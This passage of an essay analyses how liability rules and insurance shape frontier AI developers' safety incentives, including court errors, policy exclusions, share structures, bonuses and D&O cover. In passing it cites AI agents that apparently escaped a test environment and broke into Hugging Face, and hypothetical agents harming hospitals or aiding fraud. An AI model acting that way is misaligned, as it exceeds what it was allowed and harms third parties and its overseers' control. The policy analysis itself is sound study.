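Blaming users for their injuries can also reduce developers' incentive to take care. Calfee and Craswell point out that if a victim's own carelessness defeats the claim, the injurer is less likely to pay damages, no matter how careful it was. If courts often rejected claims because users had ignored a chatbot's warnings, the developer would have less reason to improve the chatbot.

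### Insuring against the court's mistakes

Shavell suggests that liability insurance should reduce the excessive care that comes from fear of court errors, such as defensive medicine. He counts this as an extra argument for insurance. In the worked example, the argument holds only for small amounts of cover.

The next table shows what the developer would pay for care and retained loss if courts were demanding. It leaves out the premium, which doesn't depend on care and so doesn't affect how much care the developer chooses.

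| Yearly spending on care | No cover | Insurer pays 15% of the liability | Insurer pays half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10.00m | $8.50m | $5.00m |
| $4m | $8.50m | $7.83m | $6.25m |
| $8m | $8.40m | $8.34m | $8.20m |

With 15 percent cover, or any share between about 3 and 27 percent, the developer minimizes its costs by spending $4 million on safety, which is the best amount for society. But it would spend nothing with half cover. If courts are erratic, no amount of this insurance would help, because the developer already spends nothing.

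Partial cover has this effect because it works like a cut in damages. A developer that retains 85 percent of its liability behaves as if courts had multiplied damages by 0.85. A common recommendation is to multiply damages by one over the chance of being held liable, to make up for the times a company escapes liability. Calfee and Craswell show that this can be a mistake when more care lowers that chance, and that the best multiplier may be below one.

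The developer might choose a small policy without any prompting. An insurer that anticipated the developer's choices would charge $675,000 for the 15 percent policy, before expenses, because it would expect the developer to spend $4 million on care. It would charge $5 million for the 50 percent policy because it would expect no care. Including the premium, the developer's average total cost is $8.4 million without insurance, $8.5 million with the 15 percent policy and $10 million with the 50 percent policy. *Legal Errors and Liability Insurance* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2008) similarly finds that court errors lead potential injurers to buy insurance, but less than full cover.

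Real policies usually pay claims up to a dollar limit rather than paying a fixed share of each one. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would pay 15 percent of a $2 billion liability from a disaster, but it could pay nearly all of a $50 million liability from a single family's lawsuit.

Lawmakers could offset generous insurance by raising damages. If the insurer paid half, damages of $170 million for the $100 million accident would leave the developer paying $85 million, just as 15 percent cover does, and it would again spend $4 million. But larger awards attract more lawsuits. Sarath (1991) finds in *Uncertain Litigation and Liability Insurance* that when standards are uncertain, the penalties needed to keep companies careful when they can insure fully may provoke too much litigation. Restricting insurance by law can then be a cheaper way to ensure care. But he finds that unrestricted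 insurance can be best if damages are set efficiently and courts make no mistakes.

### Was it a deliberate breach or a misjudgment?

An insurer can cover some kinds of carelessness and exclude others. Shavell expects policies to cover mistakes, including the court's, but not deliberate breaches. In theory, such a policy would work better than partial cover.

Suppose a policy pays in full unless the developer knowingly skipped the $4 million precaution, and the insurer can always tell whether it did. A developer facing demanding courts would spend $4 million. If it spent nothing, it would bear the full $10 million of expected liability, and if it spent $8 million, it would get no further protection. The developer would take the right amount of care, and the insurer would bear the risk of the court's mistakes.

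The result is very different if the insurer can't tell a breach from a mistake. Suppose it refuses 60 percent of claims from developers that skipped the precaution, but wrongly refuses half the claims from developers that took it. A developer's average cost, excluding the premium, is then $6 million if it skips the precaution and $6.25 million if it takes it, so it skips the precaution.

Shavell proposes that when a policy's wording is unclear, courts should consider how much control the policyholder had. Coverage should be less likely if, for example, a company knowingly bought a cheap, substandard device to get around safety requirements. This test works well for a device but badly for the release of an AI model, because managers always control the release date. An insurer could use it to refuse almost any claim about a model released too early.

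The insurer would also have to ask what the managers believed. Suppose testers want three weeks and executives give them one. This was a deliberate breach if the executives thought the model was probably dangerous, but a misjudgment if they thought two more weeks would find nothing. Many real decisions would be both. Competition gives managers a reason to believe that an accident is very unlikely, and they can honestly believe this while knowingly accepting less testing.

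The California complaint shows how such a dispute might go. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. If a court agreed, an insurer could cite the finding to refuse a claim from Hugging Face. OpenAI could answer that it had expected its test environment to contain the models. Emails in which executives expressed doubts might settle the matter.

A policy could avoid some of this by excluding events instead of states of mind. For example, the insurer could refuse to pay if the developer released a model after it failed a named test, or shortened a required testing period without written approval from its head of safety. Executives who rushed the testers without breaking a specific rule would still be covered, so the developer would also need to bear part of the loss.

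### Insurers have to guess the standard too

Insurers can spread the risk of accidents across many customers, but a single ruling could change the standard of care for every developer at once. If a court decided that developers must monitor every test of a model's hacking ability in real time, an insurer might face claims over several companies' past tests under policies it had priced for a looser standard.

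Buying insurance may even affect the standard. Courts might extend liability because an insurer will pay, a possibility Parsons calls jurisprudential hazard. In 1994 a British judge awarded damages to a young intruder whom an 82-year-old man had shot for repeatedly breaking into his shed. Amid the public outrage, the judge noted that the man was insured. Parsons wonders whether the judge would have been as willing to find him liable had he been uninsured. One case proves little, but requiring every frontier developer to carry large policies might make courts more willing to find developers negligent.

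Courts could also learn from insurers. Under the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. *Uncertainty, Insurance and the Learned Hand Formula* (2006) argues that insurance prices are often the best information available about how much care is worthwhile. If a sprinkler lowers a factory's premium by more than the sprinkler costs, a court has good reason to expect one. But courts can't learn what a precaution is worth from premiums that don't depend on a developer's care. Insurers of frontier AI would also be guessing what courts will require, so courts that relied on their premiums would be relying on guesses about their own rulings.

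### What strict liability would leave uncertain

Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that large, well-advised corporations will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. Strict liability would be harsher than negligence for most developers, but they may prefer it because they wouldn't have to guess the standard of care. In the worked example, an uninsured developer under strict liability would pay society's total cost, which is $10 million, $9 million or $12 million at the three levels of care, so it would choose to spend $4 million on care.

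The standard isn't quite this certain in the chatbot lawsuits, even though the plaintiffs rely on product liability, which lawyers often describe as strict. The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous, so a court may still have to decide how safe a reasonable design would be.

Strict liability could also be expensive. In the abstract of a paper on insurability, posted by the law professor Christopher Robinette, Geistfeld argues that developers' liability insurance would often cover losses already covered by victims' own insurance, such as health insurance, and that customers would pay for the duplication through higher prices. Geistfeld is responding to the view, shared by many scholars, that developers should be strictly liable because AI systems are so opaque that victims will usually be unable to prove negligence.

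His objection is strongest when negligence is very hard to prove. Suppose courts found negligence in only a tenth of accidents, however much the developer spent on care. The developer would spend nothing, and its expected liability would be $1 million. Under strict liability, it would spend $4 million on care, which would lower the total cost of care and harm by $1 million but raise its expected liability to $5 million. If it insured that liability at a premium that depended on its care, and expenses took 30 percent of the premium, the extra insurance would add about $1.7 million in expenses, more than the $1 million saved. But with the erratic courts, expected liability is $5 million under either rule, so strict liability would improve safety at no extra insurance cost.

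The argument is also less persuasive when the victim is a stranger to the developer, as Hugging Face was. Geistfeld is concerned with people who pay for liability through higher prices, but a company that an AI agent attacks may never have bought anything from the developer.

Under strict liability, victims would still have to prove that the developer caused the harm. In the example, an uninsured developer would spend $4 million on care only if victims could prove this in more than 80 percent of accidents. If they could prove it in 60 percent, the developer's expected cost would be $6 million with no care and $7 million with care, including the $4 million spent on it, so the developer would spend nothing.

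Doubt about causation can lead to too much care as well. Courts often make a defendant pay for all the harm if the defendant more likely than not caused it, and for none otherwise. Calfee and Craswell explain that a company unsure whether courts will find that it probably caused the harm is in the same position as one unsure of the standard of care. The company may take excessive precautions to look less likely to have caused the harm.

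Strict liability would therefore work best for accidents whose cause is easy to trace. Hugging Face knows whose agents broke in, and OpenAI's logs should record what the agents did. The families suing over suicides have transcripts of the conversations, but they must still persuade a court that the person would have lived without those conversations.

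## Do liability costs reach the people who decide how much safety work is done?

Shavell's model treats a developer as one person who pays for both care and accidents. In a real company, the finance department pays the insurer and shareholders bear the cost, while executives, team leaders and researchers decide how thoroughly to test an AI system. Each of these decision-makers may lose far less from an accident than the company does.

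### From the insurer's bill to the share price

Suppose an insurer raises a developer's yearly premium from $50 million to $100 million after a series of incidents. The finance department will probably record the increase as overhead, along with rent and legal fees, so a team that skipped its tests will have the same budget as before. The increase may not worry senior managers either, because $50 million is less than a day's revenue for a leading developer.

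A court judgment could be much larger, but it might arrive years after the accident. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, and its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion. A $1 billion judgment would equal about a quarter of that cash flow, enough for the finance chief to notice, but less than 1 percent of the money on hand. By the time the company paid, the people who had hurried the release might have sold their shares or joined a rival.

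Shareholders bear the loss through a fall in the value of their shares. Because of limited liability, they can't lose more than the shares are worth, however much the victims lose. Losses up to that limit give them a reason to want the developer to be careful, but they can act on it only if they have some influence over the managers.

### Who can stop a release?

Anthropic's shareholders have very little influence. The founders jointly own a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters and no right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder can keep a say over that vote even after giving away 98 percent of their shares. According to the prospectus, public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

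Amazon and Google have the most to lose. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that their stakes were worth about $316 billion together just after Anthropic went public in November, more than twice the seven founders' combined holdings. A $1 billion fall in Anthropic's value would cost the two companies about $290 million. But Anthropic's business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which carry almost no votes.

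A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic intends the trustees to be financially disinterested, so a judgment against the company would cost them nothing. A delayed launch would cost them nothing either, which may matter more. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company chose this arrangement because corporate law's main ways of holding directors to account push them towards shareholders' financial interests. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than a safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

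Outside investors would struggle to enforce the trust's terms. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that they would need to hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit. Sharma, who advises on international AI standards, adds that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable. The board and the trust must also approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks its rivals already create.

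Sharma suggests that before a launch, a board should ask its finance chief what a 90-day delay would cost. An insurer could ask for the same calculation. The figure wouldn't show how hard the testers had tried, but a developer that can't afford to wait 90 days probably won't wait, even if its safety framework requires it to.

OpenAI also has a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, that appoints its directors. After the company's restructuring in October 2025, the foundation held about 26 percent of it, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. Sam Altman, the chief executive, received no shares in the restructuring.

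Employee opposition can limit a board's power to dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also had a financial stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. Altman returned within five days.

Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta with a much smaller share of the stock, and Google's founders have a similar arrangement at its parent company, Alphabet. In groups like these, advertising profits would help cover a loss caused by an AI model. The manager who runs the AI division probably owns a tiny fraction of the group, so the loss would barely affect that manager's wealth.

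### What a billion-dollar loss would cost a founder

Consider one of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Quiroz-Gutierrez values each founder's shares at about $20 billion, in a company worth about $1.1 trillion. If an uninsured $1 billion judgment lowers the company's value by the same amount, the founder loses

($20 billion ÷ $1,100 billion) × $1 billion ≈ $18 million.

Gerut (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that each founder holds 1.4 to 1.5 percent, which would make the figure $14 million to $15 million. On either estimate, the founder loses about a thousandth of the holding. Anthropic's shares fell from about $97 to $85 the day after they began trading, during a general fall in technology shares. Each founder lost about $2.9 billion on paper, roughly 160 times what the judgment would cost them.

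Suppose that releasing a model early raises the chance of the judgment by 1 percentage point but adds 0.1 percent to the share price. The founder's expected loss from the early release is about $180,000, and the gain is $20 million. Insurance can't weaken this founder's incentive to be careful by much, because the judgment provides little incentive even without insurance.

A serious accident would probably lower the share price by more than the judgment, though, because customers might leave and governments might restrict the company's models. The table compares the judgment alone with an accident that cuts the share price by a tenth. (The employees' holdings and the 10 percent fall are illustrative.)

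| Decision-maker | Value of shares | Cost of a $1bn judgment | Cost of a 10% fall in the share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founder | $20bn | $18m | $2bn |
| Co-founder who has given away 80% | $4bn | $3.6m | $400m |
| Team leader | $20m | $18,000 | $2m |
| Researcher | $2m | $1,800 | $200,000 |
| Member of the trust | None | None | None |

Liability insurance doesn't compensate anyone for a fall in the share price, so the risk of one gives even a fully insured developer a reason to be careful. But this works only for accidents that investors care about. If a model helps criminals defraud thousands of strangers and nobody traces the fraud to the developer, the share price won't fall.

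All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, although the pledges aren't legally binding. This complicates the calculation, because a founder may or may not care as much about a charity's future income as about a personal fortune. Each founder also sold about $280 million of shares when the company went public, and a later accident can't reduce those proceeds.

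### Bonuses, dismissal and leaving early

Salaries hardly matter at this level. Gerut reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, now earn $1.4 million each. Their new share awards pay out in quarterly instalments over several years, as long as they stay at the company. While they wait for the shares, they have some reason to avoid an accident, but they would keep the instalments already paid if an unsafe decision came to light later.

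Elon Musk holds two share awards at SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models. The awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion, depending on the company's market value and on goals such as a colony on Mars. Awards like these give their holder a strong reason to take risks, because he gains enormously if the company meets its targets and gets nothing extra for having operated safely if it misses them.

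After a series of security failures, Microsoft announced in 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security, a goal related to safety. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to cut his cash bonus that year, and it fell from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. But his total pay rose 63 percent, to $79 million, mostly because of his share awards.

Team leaders and researchers face more pressure from their managers than from the courts. If a manager's bonus depends on releasing a model by June, a researcher who asks for another month of testing costs that manager money immediately. Trout cites extensive sociological research in which managers often resisted safety spending that conflicted with profits, partly because people in organisations tend to plan over periods too short to account for rare disasters.

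Employees' shares can also discourage warnings. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take away shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. It dropped the threat after the news site Vox reported it. Whistleblower laws now protect some safety staff who report dangers, but an employee with $2 million of shares still has a financial reason to keep a problem quiet.

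An insurer can read a bonus plan much more easily than it can judge a safety test. It could require the developer to hold back part of each bonus for releasing a model for three years, and to cancel that part if the model caused a serious accident. Staff, including those who had left, would then bear some of the loss. American stock exchanges already make listed companies recover executives' bonuses after certain accounting errors, so the mechanism is familiar. Staff might hide incidents to protect their bonuses, but the developer could reduce this risk by cancelling bonuses only for incidents that staff failed to report promptly.

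### Is it enough to punish the company?

If liability gives a company enough reason to be careful, it can use pay and discipline to make its staff careful too. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, ask whether the state should also punish employees. If the company could punish its staff as severely as necessary, it would do so to reduce its own liability, and the state would not need to. But often the worst a company can do is dismiss someone, whereas the state can send them to prison.

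Suppose an engineer can save a week's work, worth $5,000 to her, by skipping a containment check. The check lowers the chance of a $100 million accident by 0.1 percentage points, which prevents $100,000 of expected harm. If the company can punish her only after an accident, it needs a penalty of more than $5 million to make the check worth her while. Dismissal might cost her $500,000 in shares she hasn't yet received. Multiplied by 0.1 percent, that is a threat worth $500, so she skips the check. A state fine of $5 million wouldn't help either, since she couldn't pay it. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

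The company can do much better if its logs record whether the engineer ran the check. If it catches half of all skipped checks and dismisses the engineers responsible, skipping one costs her an average of $250,000. An employer can often see its staff's work far better than an insurer can, so holding the company liable may be enough to make engineers careful, even when outsiders can't tell whether they were. But the company has to look at the logs, and full cover at a fixed premium removes its financial reason to do so.

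For dismissal to be a deterrent, staff must also have something to lose. A company can give them more to lose by paying above the going rate. Frontier developers pay very well, but so do their rivals, and a skilled researcher may find another job within weeks. Losing shares that are forfeited on departure is therefore a stronger threat than losing the salary.

This reasoning is weakest for the people at the top, because they run the company's disciplinary system. Employees can't dismiss a chief executive for approving a launch too early, so if the board can't or won't act, personal liability may be the only sanction left. But companies often reimburse their managers for legal costs and penalties, which shifts the cost back to shareholders.

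Making the company pay more can also discourage it from investigating its own staff. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, point out that such an investigation may uncover offences that would otherwise have stayed secret, and the company would then have to pay for them. Suppose a developer has ten lapses a year, each costing it $10 million if it becomes public, and outsiders discover a fifth of them. Its expected cost is $20 million. An internal investigation team would prevent four lapses but reveal five of the other six, raising the expected cost to about $52 million. The developer would be better off without the team, even though the team would make everyone else safer.

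Arlen and Kraakman propose reducing the penalty for companies that monitor their staff and report what they find. If each reported lapse cost only $2 million, the developer's expected cost with the team would be about $12 million, and the developer would have a reason to investigate. An insurer could copy this by waiving the deductible for incidents the developer reports within a few days.

Extremely harsh penalties may make the problem worse. Hamdani and Klement argue that such penalties can discourage monitoring inside professional firms, and they discuss Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction. A partner who uncovers a colleague's misconduct may put everyone's job at risk. A safety researcher might be similarly reluctant to uncover evidence that could bankrupt the developer, especially if most of the researcher's savings are in its shares.

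### Insurance for the executives themselves

Companies usually buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance for their leaders. Griffith's *D&O Insurance and the Ability of Shareholder Litigation to Deter* divides this insurance into three parts. One pays executives for losses the company can't cover, another repays the company for executives' losses it does cover, and the third pays the company's own losses when it is a defendant.

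The people who sue a company's leaders are mostly shareholders. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's records, the hospital would sue the developer, and the developer's liability insurers might pay. If the news then lowered the share price, shareholders might sue the executives for misleading them about safety, and the directors and officers (D&O) insurers might pay. American shareholders can also sue leaders who, in bad faith, failed to set up or use a system for monitoring legal compliance. *Director Essentials*, from the company directors' association NACD, notes that recent rulings allow such claims against officers as well as directors. State law doesn't let the company waive or reimburse this kind of liability, so insurance matters more.

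Boeing is the most relevant example. Two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Shareholders accused the directors of neglecting safety, and in 2021 the directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Insurers paid all of it, and directors rarely pay anything themselves. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Black, Cheffins and Klausner found only 13 cases over 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had done so.

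D&O insurers could make up for this by watching executives closely. Baker and Griffith (2007) interviewed underwriters, brokers and others in the industry and found that insurers did try to price each company's governance. Underwriters met senior managers and paid more attention to a company's culture and its leaders' character than to formal rules. This suggests that insurers can charge for something they couldn't write into a contract, which is encouraging for AI safety. But according to *Failed Governance* (2018), a review of the pair's later book, their evidence shows that premiums don't really vary with risk.

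There is less disagreement about what happens after the insurer sells the policy. In *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, also from 2007, Baker and Griffith found that D&O insurers did almost nothing to prevent losses. Insurers that cover buildings or injured workers often insist on safety measures, but Insurance Journal (2007) summarises the study as finding that D&O insurers neither required nor provided them. D&O insurers also let executives choose their own lawyers. Baker and Griffith blame this partly on the fact that managers choose the policy but shareholders pay for it, so managers have little reason to pick an insurer that will supervise them.

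*Changing Guards* (Verstein, 2022) argues that insurers have little reason to care how well a company is run, because an insurer that pays a large claim can recover the money by charging the same company more in later years. Shareholders then pay for the misconduct through the higher premiums, while the executives responsible may pay nothing. Verstein proposes making companies change insurers regularly, so that the old insurer can't recover its losses. For AI, the drawback is that each new insurer would have to start learning how the developer works. An insurer also can't recover its losses from a company that a disaster has bankrupted, so insurers may already have more reason to watch for disasters of that size.

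Two studies bear on whether this cover changes how executives behave. Chalmers, Dann and Harford (2002), in *Managerial Opportunism?*, studied 72 companies that went public between 1992 and 1996. The more D&O cover a company bought at the offering, the worse its shares performed over the next three years. Lin, Officer and Zou (2011), in *Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance and Acquisition Outcomes*, found that Canadian companies with more cover made takeovers that investors liked less, and tended to pay more for them.

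Both results are consistent with moral hazard but don't prove it. Managers who know their shares are overpriced have reason to expect lawsuits and buy more insurance, and the shares would fall later even if the insurance didn't change the managers' behaviour. Chalmers and colleagues lean towards this explanation. Companies planning risky takeovers might also buy more cover in advance. The best studies of drivers avoided this problem by using changes in insurance that the drivers hadn't chosen. Even a study of takeovers that did the same would be weak evidence about safety testing.

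Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus mentions rising D&O costs. Any company that goes public gains thousands of new shareholders who might sue, so the rising costs don't show that insurers have judged Anthropic's safety work. Insurance Business' *D&O in the AI era* reports that insurers are paying more attention to AI, but mainly to what companies tell investors about it. This could help a little. A D&O insurer would want to know whether a developer runs the tests it describes in public, because a false description could lead to a lawsuit. The insurer would have less reason to ask whether those tests were any good.

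### Are these leaders moved by money at all?

People who could already retire as billionaires may not care much about another $18 million. Anthropic's founders say they want AI to benefit humanity, and their pledge to give away most of their shares makes that more believable. Altman ran OpenAI for years without a significant stake in it. If beliefs and rivalry drive such people, neither liability nor insurance will change their decisions much.

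Their beliefs may make them careful even without lawsuits, but the same beliefs can justify a risky release. Someone who thinks that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that rivals would handle it worse, can conclude that staying ahead is the safe choice. Anthropic's rules allow this argument but require extra approval when the company relies on it heavily. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and a leader who believes that will find it very hard to wait.

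Money still affects what such leaders can do. They need investors, customers and large amounts of computing power, and many of their employees have mortgages and unsold shares. Trout cites evidence that companies with thin profit margins have less safe products or more injuries at work, whatever their managers believe. A finance chief who has to explain a $1 billion judgment may support the safety team in the next argument about a launch date, even if the loss matters little to the founders.

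A large enough judgment would also matter to a leader who cares only about winning and not about personal wealth. A $50 billion judgment would take more than a third of the money Anthropic had on hand before it went public, and could leave it unable to pay for the computing power it needs to keep up. Such a leader would have good reason to prevent that, unless an insurer had promised to pay.
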